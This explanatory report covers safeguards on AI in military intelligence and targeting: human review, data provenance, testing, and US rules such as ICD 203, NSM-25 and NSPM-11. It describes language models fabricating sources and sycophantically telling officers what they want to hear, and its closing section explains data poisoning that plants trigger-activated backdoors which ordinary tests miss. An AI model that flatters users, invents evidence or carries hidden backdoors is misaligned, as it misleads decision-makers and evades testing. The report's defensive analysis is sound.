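# Safeguards on AI in military intelligence and weapons development

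## What does AI do in military intelligence and weapons, and why do militaries ask for caution?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, draft assessments, propose targets, write weapon software and guide weapons. Safeguards on these uses range from laws to labels on satellite images. The main ones are human review, data provenance and testing. In human review, a person with the authority to change or reject an AI output examines it before anyone uses it. Data provenance is the record of where data came from, when someone collected it and who has changed it since. Testing takes place both before a system enters service and afterwards. How much these safeguards protect depends on whether anyone has to follow them and whether they still work when people are in a hurry.

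### The intelligence cycle

Intelligence agencies describe their work as a cycle. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle*, a short public briefing, divides it into five steps. In planning and direction, officers take a question from a policymaker and list what they know and what they still need to find out. In collection, the agency gathers information openly from newspapers and broadcasts, or secretly from listening devices, hidden cameras and satellites. Processing turns the raw material into something an analyst can read, such as a translated document or a description of a satellite photograph. In analysis and production, analysts combine the information and judge what is happening, why, and what might come next. In dissemination, the agency delivers the written result to the policymaker, who may come back with more questions.

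Military versions vary a little. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) summarises US joint doctrine, which adds evaluation and feedback as a sixth category and treats all six as running continuously through a campaign. British doctrine, in the Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations*, uses "processing" for the whole conversion of data into intelligence, including work that the CIA would call analysis.

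Military intelligence first used AI to process data, because that was the stage with the backlog. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Image recognition, also called computer vision, finds and labels vehicles, aircraft or buildings so that analysts can start with the most relevant images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps for the US government, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that such software points analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

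Language models, which generate text using patterns learned from very large amounts of writing, process words at the same stage. One commercial product filters music out of intercepted radio traffic, translates the Russian speech and summarizes it in bullet points.

Intelligence agencies have since begun using AI for analysis. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment, and compare drafts with the agency's standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis also said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said that no humans were involved in producing that report. Ellis, however, promised that the software "won't do the thinking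 for our analysts", though drafting a key judgment comes close to doing so.

Targeting software is used where intelligence and operations overlap. The duties of US military intelligence include nominating targets, supporting attacks on them and assessing the damage afterwards, and a single program can now assist with all three.

### Maven Smart System

The best-documented program of this kind is Maven Smart System. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account of the system.

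Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence, documents, and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. An expert quoted in Al-Monitor (2026) called the system "essentially an overlay". Much of its value comes from combining these sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analysing it.

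The operator looks at a map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target in a live video or satellite feed. The operator selects one, and the software lists and ranks the aircraft or other weapons within reach and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator picks an option, orders the strike and watches its effect through the same feeds. A layer of language models lets users ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and request possible courses of action. Anthropic's model Claude originally powered that layer. In October 2026 Palantir's technology chief said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

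Use of the Maven Smart System has grown fast. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that about 50,000 people had access in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the start of a war with Iran in which US forces used Maven to help choose and strike targets. Every US combatant command uses it, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics, supply chains and budgeting. Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland signed a contract for it in November. The US Army has been preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators.

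CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgment, but its evidence is mostly about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, for instance, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The comparison doesn't show how often the smaller cell approved a wrong target, and a cell with a hundredth of the staff has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

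### Three uses that rules treat differently

In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues, a group of ethicists and engineers, object to treating "military AI" as one thing. They show that systems fail in different ways depending on the job. For safeguards, the useful division is between AI that helps write an assessment, AI that proposes targets, and a weapon that selects and engages targets itself.

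An intelligence assessment is a document, and several people usually handle it before it can lead to any use of force. Mistakes still matter, and AI tools can make them. A face-recognition tool can match a photograph to the wrong man, and a speech tool can flag a harmless local expression as a threat. But someone can ask for the source, compare the claim with other reporting and send the draft back.

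Software that proposes targets is a kind of decision-support system, which analyses data and makes recommendations while a person formally decides. Maven, with its ranked options, is one example. Another is Lavender, an Israeli system known mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. It scores people on data such as phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Wood and colleagues point out that an analytic tool and a targeting tool may make exactly the same error. The consequences differ, however, and so does the temptation to rely on a ranked list for a grave moral decision.

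An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Simple versions, such as missiles that home in on radar transmitters, have existed for decades. Ukrainian firms now sell "last mile" modules that carry a drone to its target after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. Since no one reviews the final choice, over-trust at the moment of firing matters less and the machine's reliability matters more. Wood and colleagues discuss Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker trained its targeting algorithm on more than 800,000 image frames. At 24 frames per second, that is less than ten hours of film. The comparison is rough, since well-chosen stills vary more than continuous footage, but it shows that a buyer can learn little from a large frame count.

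Human control is usually described in terms of a loop. A person "in the loop" must approve each action, while a person "on the loop" supervises a system that acts unless they stop it. In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025), Persi Paoli and Afina, of the UN's disarmament research institute, add a "human-off-the-loop" case and give the example of a warship facing a swarm of drones, which might need advance authority to let its defences fire without a person's approval.

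These categories overlap in practice. According to Rozouvan in *Special Report*, Palantir representatives told Janes, a defence publisher, that parts of the company's platform can be automated up to the point where a person approves a target and the software connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval with a single tap on a phone or tablet, and everything around that step was automatic.

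*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), written at the US National Defense University, describes how a person can go from making decisions to supervising software without any change in formal authority. At first the software gathers data and makes recommendations. Later it filters and ranks the options before anyone sees them, while the pace of operations leaves less time to think. The person can still reject options, but only those the software shows. Annett and Giordano base this argument on general knowledge of how people adapt to reliable tools and report no measurements of their own.

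### Five ways of failing

Two US Air Force units warn in Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* that language models are prone to hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and also fabricate sources. A draft intelligence assessment might cite an intercept that doesn't exist. In most professions a reader could look up the reference, but much intelligence reporting is secret, and few readers of a finished assessment can open the original.

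Old data causes a different kind of error, one that can occur even when the software works perfectly. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but the army moved out two years ago and a school moved in. A model that reports "barracks" has accurately reproduced an outdated record. Annett and Giordano add that if staff judge the result of a strike from the same feeds used to select the target, they infer the outcome instead of observing it, and the error in the record can remain uncorrected after the strike.

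Adversaries can also try to deceive AI systems, for example by placing decoys under a satellite's path or flooding social media with invented eyewitness accounts. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a security company's study of Chinese military intelligence, warns that China's counterintelligence services could use generative AI to produce convincing false material for Western analysts to find. A model that summarises a thousand posts about a fleet leaving port may treat their agreement as confirmation even if one office wrote them all. According to the Congressional Research Service, US doctrine already calls for analysts to counter deception by confirming their conclusions with several methods, but this helps only if the methods do not all rely on the same false material.

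Language models also tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. An officer who asks for signs that an enemy brigade is about to attack may get a persuasive list of them. If the officer had asked what the brigade was doing, the answer might have mentioned that it was short of fuel. Sycophancy is harder to catch than a hallucination because every sentence in the answer can be true.

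The last failure is automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, says that heavy mental load, time pressure and high stakes all make it worse. A command post has all three. Suppose an operator has half a minute to decide on a strike, sees a yellow box around a truck, and hears on the radio that an aid convoy is on the same road. An operator with automation bias would approve the strike anyway. Persi Paoli and Afina also describe the opposite fault, "algorithmic aversion", in which people never trust the machine and lose any benefit it offers. They recommend training against both.

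Automation bias is more worrying than the other four problems because it stops reviewers from catching them. To catch an invented source, a stale record, a planted story or a slanted answer, a reviewer has to doubt the output and have the time and separate evidence to check it.

### How far different instruments bind

Militaries can impose that checking through instruments that vary widely in strength. International law, including the Geneva Conventions, is the strongest and binds states. The main weaker instruments are listed below.

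| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Those it names, until the legislature changes it | The US Code's chapter on defence intelligence |
| Directive | The head of a ministry | The ministry and its forces; the ministry can rewrite it | Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons |
| Internal policy | An agency or commander | Staff under that authority | Operating procedures; rules of engagement |
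| Contract term | A buyer and a supplier | Both parties, while the contract lasts | A supplier's limits on how a military uses its model |
| Ethical principle | A government or alliance | Nobody directly | NATO's principles of responsible use |
| Published advice | Researchers, officials, staff colleges | Nobody | A policy note with recommendations |

A safeguard's rank on this list is a poor guide to its effect. A statute may never mention AI, while a rule of engagement that forbids firing until a person has confirmed the target applies to soldiers immediately. Contract terms can be strong but short-lived. CSIS recounts that when Anthropic refused in 2026 to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Principles gain force when they are written into binding requirements. "Explainability" has little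 force until a tender makes it a condition of winning the contract, which is why Persi Paoli and Afina regard procurement as one of the more practical routes.

### Caution without an enforceable rule

A caution norm is an expectation, binding or not, that people will introduce AI gradually, treat its output as provisional and check that output before anyone relies on it. Such a norm can appear in any of the instruments above, in a habit or in a speech by an agency's director.

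In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, called for "AI humility", saying that a human may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning of attack and the safety of navigation. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the agency had begun to label products that no person had touched as "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), with a note on whether software had interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. The label lets a commander ask questions but does not require it. The agency adopted it because such products were already reaching senior readers without a human check.

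Norms like this appear before enforceable rules for several reasons. Persi Paoli and Afina observe that treaties are hard to negotiate in current world politics while the technology keeps spreading, and that general legal duties need translating into instructions an operator can follow. Principles can guide conduct where the law does not yet specify what to do. Commanders also have a self-interested reason to want checking, whether or not a court could ever order it, because an army that believes a false report wastes missiles, kills people it did not mean to kill and may miss the real threat. Finally, some binding rules are secret because states often classify doctrine and procedures, so the lack of a published rule is weak evidence that none exists.

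An unenforced norm of continuous checking is weak because checking uses up some of the time the system saves, and militaries usually buy these systems for speed. Annett and Giordano see a constant temptation to skip the checks when operations move quickly.

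## Who must check an intelligence report made with AI?

The head of a US intelligence agency is responsible for the quality of every analytic report the agency releases, whether a person or a model wrote it. But the main published rules do not specify who, if anyone, must read an AI draft before release. For about nineteen months, agencies at least had to warn readers when a report relied on AI alone, but President Donald Trump withdrew that rule in June 2026.

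Policymakers who read an intelligence report can seldom check it themselves. *ai and expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. A policymaker cannot observe another government's deliberations, so an intelligence service watches that government and interprets much of what it sees. If the service uses a model for some of that interpretation, the policymaker still has to take the result on trust.

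### The standards for all analysis

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for written analysis in *Analytic Standards*, usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI established the standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and 2023. The 2015 text covers every analytic product and never mentions AI, so it does not exempt machine-written reports.

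The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", or professional method. ODNI's public summary, *IC Analytic Standards*, lists the same nine after the 2023 revision. Applied to an AI draft, they would require roughly the following.

| Tradecraft standard | What an AI draft would need |
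|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources, data and methods | Real sources, with their age, possible bias and risk of deception; arguably also a statement that a model did the analysis |
| Explain uncertainty | A likelihood from the directive's fixed scale, and the reasons for doubt |
| Separate intelligence from assumptions and judgments | A clear line between the contents of an intercept and the model's inference from it |
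| Analyse alternatives | Other plausible explanations, and the signs that would point to them |
| Show relevance to the customer | Implications for the reader's decisions, not general background |
| Argue clearly and logically | One main message, support for each judgment, and the contrary evidence |
| Explain changes in judgment | A comparison with earlier reports, which the model must be able to search |
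| Judge accurately | A definite answer to hard questions, because hedging everything also breaches the standard |
| Use visuals where they help | Maps and charts that are as accurate as the text |

A model can easily learn some of the directive's rules. The directive assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely" (55 to 80 percent) and "very likely" (80 to 95 percent), and it forbids writers to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. A report written by software can follow both rules and still be wrong about the enemy.

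Confidence is harder to check. In the directive, it means the analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgment, which depends on the logic and on the quantity and quality of the source material. A model can write "high confidence" after any sentence, so someone still has to check whether, for example, three reports supporting the sentence came from separate sources or all from the same one.

The standard on alternatives is the best defence against sycophancy. A draft breaches that standard if it lists every sign of an attack but leaves out the brigade's fuel shortage. The timeliness standard limits how long anyone can spend looking for such gaps, because a warning that arrives after the attack also breaches the directive, however carefully it was checked.

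Agency heads must make sure their agencies' reports meet the standards. They must also run an internal evaluation programme, report on it every year, and appoint someone to handle analysts' concerns. An analyst whose concerns are not resolved this way can speak confidentially to an ombuds at ODNI. ODNI also evaluates hundreds of finished reports, surveys thousands of analysts and managers, and interviews senior readers.

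These checks have two weaknesses when a model does the writing. Evaluators review only some reports, and only after they are finished, so if AI multiplies the number of reports, the same staff will cover a smaller share. The ombuds depends on analysts to notice problems and complain, and if no analyst wrote the report, there may be nobody to do so.

### The 2020 ethics principles

In 2020, ODNI issued its first community-wide guidance on AI, which consisted of six ethical principles and a longer framework for applying them. The principles call for AI that is lawful, transparent and accountable, objective, centred on people, secure, and grounded in science. The framework is a set of questions for staff who buy, build or use AI, such as which decisions a human should make and who is accountable for the result.

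Neither document includes guidance for analysts on when a draft is fit to release. The government's later rules treated the ethics framework as optional. The White House's 2024 framework encouraged agencies to adopt a list of good practices, and mentioned the ethics framework in a footnote within that list.

### The October 2024 framework

President Joe Biden introduced duties specific to AI on 24 October 2024, when he signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. The White House's companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the details. It applied to AI in "national security systems", the government computer systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information.

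One rule directly barred agencies from producing and circulating intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs" unless it carried warnings clear enough for readers to recognise that fact. Although the rule was listed among prohibited uses, in practice it was a labelling requirement. An agency could send out a report that no person had read, provided it included the warning. The rule was also narrow because of the word "solely". If a model wrote nine paragraphs and an analyst added a tenth, the agency could argue that no warning was required.

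Agencies also could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained people overseeing the estimate. They had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

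Agencies could pursue "high-impact" uses, the tier below the prohibited ones, under certain conditions. These included identifying people in real time from biometrics for military action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and using AI as the sole means of producing and circulating finished intelligence. A general definition also covered any AI output that served as a principal basis for a decision that posed a significant risk to national security. That could include an assessment that a model mostly wrote and an analyst approved.

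For a high-impact use, an agency had to assess the risks and benefits in writing, examine the quality of the data, and test the system in realistic conditions. Where feasible, a reviewer outside the development team had to evaluate the system. The agency also had to train operators in the system's limits, take steps against automation bias, and keep monitoring the system after launch.

The wording on human oversight was loose. Agencies had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of decisions based on AI, make clear who was accountable, and set up a way to take hard cases to senior leaders. An agency could meet that duty without having an analyst verify each report. Its chief AI officer could also waive any of the minimum practices for up to a year at a time, after stating in writing why the practice would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer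 had to notify the White House of a waiver within three days, and the department had to publish a yearly count.

Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to adopt these practices, and then operated under them for little more than a year.

### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a replacement for NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The 2024 framework existed to carry out NSM-25, so its prohibitions and minimum practices ended too. The rescission does not appear to affect the 2020 ethics documents, which are older, or Directive 203, which has a separate legal basis.

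The first of the new policy's four pillars, adoption, requires agencies to find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and give staff the most advanced models without delay. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) includes intelligence analysis among those missions. The second pillar, adaptation, directs agencies to take commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers and fit them to the job, and to build their own only where commercial products are inadequate.

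The third pillar, assurance, requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one also does so outside the conditions its designers intended. Steerability means people can shape the system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives. Controllability means they can monitor its operation and results and correct it as needed. If that last definition were applied to a written report, an agency could issue the report first and withdraw it later. The pillar also requires testing, and contracts that stop suppliers from switching off or altering a system without approval.

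The fourth pillar, accountability, forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias, or unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and requires respect for civil liberties and privacy. Commanders, directors and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations" at every level of command. Because these obligations concern rights, a commander who relies on an invented source has not obviously breached any of them. An agency head's clearest duty regarding the accuracy of analysis is still the one in Directive 203.

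Most of the remaining text sets tasks with deadlines of 90 or 120 days. The Pentagon had to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and agencies had to buy models from several suppliers more quickly. Officials also had to write common testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risk, share data and models between agencies, plan new computing centres, and create a reserve of outside experts. A training course has to teach staff the limits of AI as well as its uses, which could help reviewers. Each agency head must bring existing policies into line and review them every year.

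The memorandum's most important task for intelligence reports was a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It assigned this to the director of the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for such systems. A week after the memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) dealt with how the committee itself is governed.

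No published version of the AI policy was known by early December 2026. The policy may still exist, because the officials could have circulated it within government, and NSPM-11 separately ordered a classified annex. It may contain requirements similar to the budget office's rules for civilian agencies, since the drafters were told to stay as close to those rules as is appropriate. The rules require testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact AI. Copying them faithfully would restore much of the 2024 framework, but not necessarily the warning on AI-only reports, because that rule was written for intelligence agencies.

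### Labels on machine-made products

Now that the 2024 warning is gone, labelling depends mainly on each agency's choice. NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label is the best-known case. According to Breaking Defense, Whitworth suggested in 2025 that NGA was the first of the 18 agencies to label such products routinely. Software also writes the label, using each product's details. NGA would not release an image of the template or the full wording, so outsiders can't judge how clear the label is to a hurried reader.

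This kind of label works best for products made entirely by AI. Those written by both people and AI are harder to describe and probably more common. If one of the CIA's AI "coworkers" drafts a key judgment and an analyst approves it, the reader would want to know how closely the analyst looked at the evidence, but the 2024 rule would not have required a warning. The closest requirement still in force is Directive 203's first tradecraft standard, under which reports should identify the methods behind their judgments. An agency could reasonably read "methods" to include a language model, but the 2015 text is not clear on this.

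### What Congress requires

Congress sets rules for the intelligence agencies in yearly Intelligence Authorization Acts, which a presidential memorandum cannot repeal. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the US Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

Two of its sections reinforce Directive 203 through surveys, training and reporting. One requires an annual survey of analytic objectivity across the intelligence community. It also requires five organisations, including NGA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, to survey the staff who produce intelligence at least once a year for two years. The questions cover perceived bias or politicisation, the kinds of report most prone to it, and whether staff raised their concerns with an ombuds. The other requires separate training on the analytic standards, including how to report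 a breach. It also expands an existing report to list every intelligence product that drew a complaint in the past year.

Neither section mentions AI, though both could reveal AI errors. For example, a survey might show that analysts distrust AI-drafted summaries more than other products.

A third section deals with AI itself. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, shows that each agency must have a chief AI officer. Each agency head must also track and evaluate the performance of the AI the agency buys or builds, on criteria including efficacy, safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness. This is the firmest AI-specific duty now in force, but it covers AI systems rather than individual reports. An agency could comply fully and find that a drafting tool performs well on average, yet still send out a bad report that no one had read.

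The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) reached the Senate calendar on 20 May 2026, but as a committee bill it was not legally binding.

### One report from draft to release

Suppose a US defence analyst asks a model whether a foreign brigade is about to cross a border. The model reads several hundred intercepts and image reports and writes two pages concluding that an attack is likely. It leaves out four intercepts in which the brigade's officers complain that they have no fuel.

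| Step | Check | Is it mandatory now? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency adopts the model | The agency head evaluates its performance | Yes, by statute |
| The agency prepares to use it for reports | Staff assess the risks in writing and test it in realistic conditions | The detailed 2024 duties have gone; NSPM-11 requires testing in general terms |
| The model writes the draft | The text describes its sources, explains doubt and weighs alternatives | Yes, under Directive 203 |
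| The draft reaches the analyst | The analyst compares it with the original intercepts and images | Not expressly under Directive 203's 2015 text, section 6602 or NSPM-11; the agency's own rules may require it |
| The office formats the report | A label tells readers that a model wrote it | The 2024 rule on AI-only reports has gone; NGA labels its own products |
| The agency releases the report | The agency head ensures that it meets the analytic standards | Yes, under Directive 203 |
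| Commanders have read it | Evaluators sample finished reports, and analysts can complain | Yes, under Directive 203 and statute |

The draft breaches Directive 203 (2015) because it ignores contrary evidence. Only someone who goes back to the intercepts will notice, and the published rules leave that step to the agency. An agency head must ensure good analysis and so has good reason to order this comparison, and many agencies probably do it. But the directive does not clearly stop an agency from having a second model compare drafts with their sources while a person reads one report in twenty. The first outside check to catch the omitted fuel shortage might then come from an evaluator weeks later, after commanders had moved their own forces.

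### Were these guardrails or delays?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the administration removed protections that worked. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework banned specific uses and set out concrete steps for risky ones, while NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect rights but does not explain how. EPIC also objects that the new text refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

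Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), a summary for military readers, is more favorable to the memorandum but finds a similar gap. It calls the civil liberties commitments unusually clear but notes that no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty supports them, which leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for upholding them. The missing governance policy matters here because its drafters had orders to include reporting requirements.

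The administration replies that the old rules slowed agencies down while rivals moved ahead. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House says that NSM-25 burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left forces dependent on single suppliers. Current and former intelligence officials also see risks in waiting. In DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe says that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist". Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in the essay *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the intelligence community could become obsolete before it notices.

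Two former officials see less of a break than either side does. They give separate assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change and approves of the emphasis on accountable humans. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Both want Congress to play a larger role, and Nguyen wants it to write the memorandum's main safeguards into law.

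The administration's complaint that the framework caused delays is weak for intelligence reports. Neither the memorandum nor the fact sheet gives an example of a report or tool that the framework delayed, and chief AI officers could already waive a practice that got in the way of critical operations. The warning on AI-only reports took only a line of text. The complaint is more plausible for full risk assessments and independent evaluations, which do take time. Critics, however, offer no evidence that the framework ever caught a bad report. Agencies clearly lost a common minimum standard and the public count of how often they departed from it.

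The director of national intelligence approves revisions to Directive 203, and could restore the warning without an act of Congress by adding a sentence that requires every agency to disclose when a model wrote a report. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the current director, Jay Clayton, also took charge of AI policy at the White House in October. He is therefore responsible for both the standards of analysis and much of the policy that is speeding up the use of AI.

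## How can the data behind an AI assessment be traced?

To check an AI-written assessment, a reviewer has to trace a sentence in the report back to the photograph or intercept behind it. That works only if people kept a record at each step and linked the records. US rules now call for intelligence agencies to keep most of these records, but the rules are looser for old data, urgent reports and secret sources, all of which are common in targeting.

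### The chain of records

An AI assessment draws on evidence and a model, each with its own history. A sensor or a person supplied the evidence on a certain date, and other people then copied, converted and labelled it. The model learned from a training set and went through a series of versions. When a user types a prompt (a question or instruction), the model uses the evidence to answer it.

The barracks that became a school in the earlier invented example is called "Building 14" here. A satellite photographed it in March 2023, when soldiers still lived there, and the school moved in during late 2024. In November 2026 an analyst asks a model for military buildings near a bridge.

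| Step | What the record should hold | Building 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The sensor, person or document that supplied the information | A commercial satellite photograph |
| Collection date | When the sensor saw the building, not when someone filed the image | 3 March 2023 |
| Handling | Who moved, converted or changed the data, and when | Staff moved it to a new database in January 2026 |
| Label | Who or what decided what the image shows, and on what basis | An analyst wrote "barracks" in March 2023 |
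| Training set | What the model learned from, and who labelled it | Military reports up to 2025 |
| Model version | The exact model and its settings | Version 4.2 |
| Prompt | The question, and the documents the model could search | "List military buildings within 2 km of the bridge" |
| Output | The unedited answer, with a link to each record behind it | "Building 14: barracks, in use" |
| Human edits | What the reviewer opened, changed and approved | The analyst corrected a street name and approved the text |

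Anyone who compares the out-of-date entry's collection date with the date of the report will see that the evidence is more than three and a half years old. But a collection date is easy to lose. If the new database stamped the entry "last updated January 2026", a reader who saw only that stamp would think the information was ten months old. A well-designed database would also record when someone last confirmed that the entry was still true.

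A reviewer can also catch errors when checking the output. The evidence supports "barracks in March 2023", but the model wrote "in use", which nothing in the chain supports. The analyst would have noticed this by opening the photograph.

The other links would not have helped. Retraining the model on better data would have left the old entry in the database. None of these records could reveal the school either. They show only that nobody had checked the site since 2023, and finding out what is there now requires a new photograph or report.

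Once someone discovers the school, the agency needs to find every report and target list that relied on the entry. An ODNI technical specification for recording source citations could help. It is partly meant to let the people who gather data see how, and how often, others use it.

### What US rules require

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, known as Directive 206, is the rule most likely to catch the problem with Building 14. It dates from 2015, before today's language models. It requires a numbered endnote for each source that a judgment depends on, and the note should point to the most original source available. Analysts must also add a description when the information in a source is much older than the source itself, so a 2026 database entry based on a 2023 photograph should carry a note about the photograph's age.

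Directive 206 has two gaps that matter for targeting. It covers only the types of product that agencies designate, so a target list may fall outside it. In a crisis, or for time-sensitive military operations, an agency can also send out a report without full sourcing and reissue it within 30 days, by which time the strike may be over.

ODNI added a standard for open-source and commercial information, ICS 206-01, in December 2024. Federal News Network reports that the standard replaced an unpublished 2017 version and covers AI-generated reporting. According to a guide by Pangea Research, it treats an AI tool as a source, which the analyst must cite in enough detail for a reader to judge the output. For a text generator, the citation includes details such as the model version and the prompt. A sample citation from Babel Street, a software vendor, includes the user's request for a formal tone.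 If a commercial provider did not create the data it sells, the citation should name the original owner and describe any changes. The citation requirements are less clear when a model has processed only classified images.

Another directive, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Data Management*, directs agencies to catalogue their data and put common tags on everything they collect or add from then on. Older electronic data needs tags only "to the extent practicable", although it is the most likely to contain stale entries.

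ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the main rule for the model's side of the chain. It requires agencies to track where their AI came from throughout its life, list each model in a central registry and audit it periodically. Agencies must also keep inputs and outputs traceable "to the maximum extent practicable". The directive orders standards for documenting training data, which the U.S. Code requires for synthetic data (generated by a computer), augmented data (such as altered copies of real images) and imputed data (estimates that fill gaps).

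Directive 505 also requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. This duty is broader than the 2024 warning on AI-only reports, and would probably cover a report that a model drafted and an analyst polished. Agencies can omit the notice to protect operations, sources or security, and the duty does not cover unmodified AI tools that are free to the public.

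It is uncertain how much of this still applies after NSPM-11, because Directive 505 was partly meant to carry out the rescinded NSM-25. But the directive is also based on statutes. If the labelling duty still applies, the loss of the 2024 warning matters less than it first appears.

Air Combat Command's *Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026), issued on 27 May, is mandatory for most units of the US Air Force's main combat command. It defines "lineage" as a reproducible description of data's path from its source to its current location, including every alteration. Commanders must map how their data sets flow, attach a minimum set of tags, and register every AI model and use. The instruction also calls for a list of AI outputs that need human review because of low accuracy, high risk or poor data.

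These duties are weaker for the command's intelligence units, which must follow a separate data manual. Their specialised data sets are exempt from the common registry. Other units can seek wing-level waivers from the mapping requirement. Commanders assess their own units' progress each year.

Advice for developers is similar. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, from the Pentagon's toolkit on responsible AI, asks teams whether they plan to document provenance. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, an unsigned draft on test, evaluation, verification and validation, calls for measures to assure the "custody, provenance, and quality" of training and testing data. Its 22 practices closely match those in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary by the think tank CNAS. CNAS attributes the practices to American,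 Indian, European and Chinese experts who worked on them unofficially for nearly two years. The practices do not bind any government, but specialists from rival powers were able to agree on them.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can "poison" a model by planting examples in its training data. One aim is to create a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests can miss it because they do not contain the trigger.

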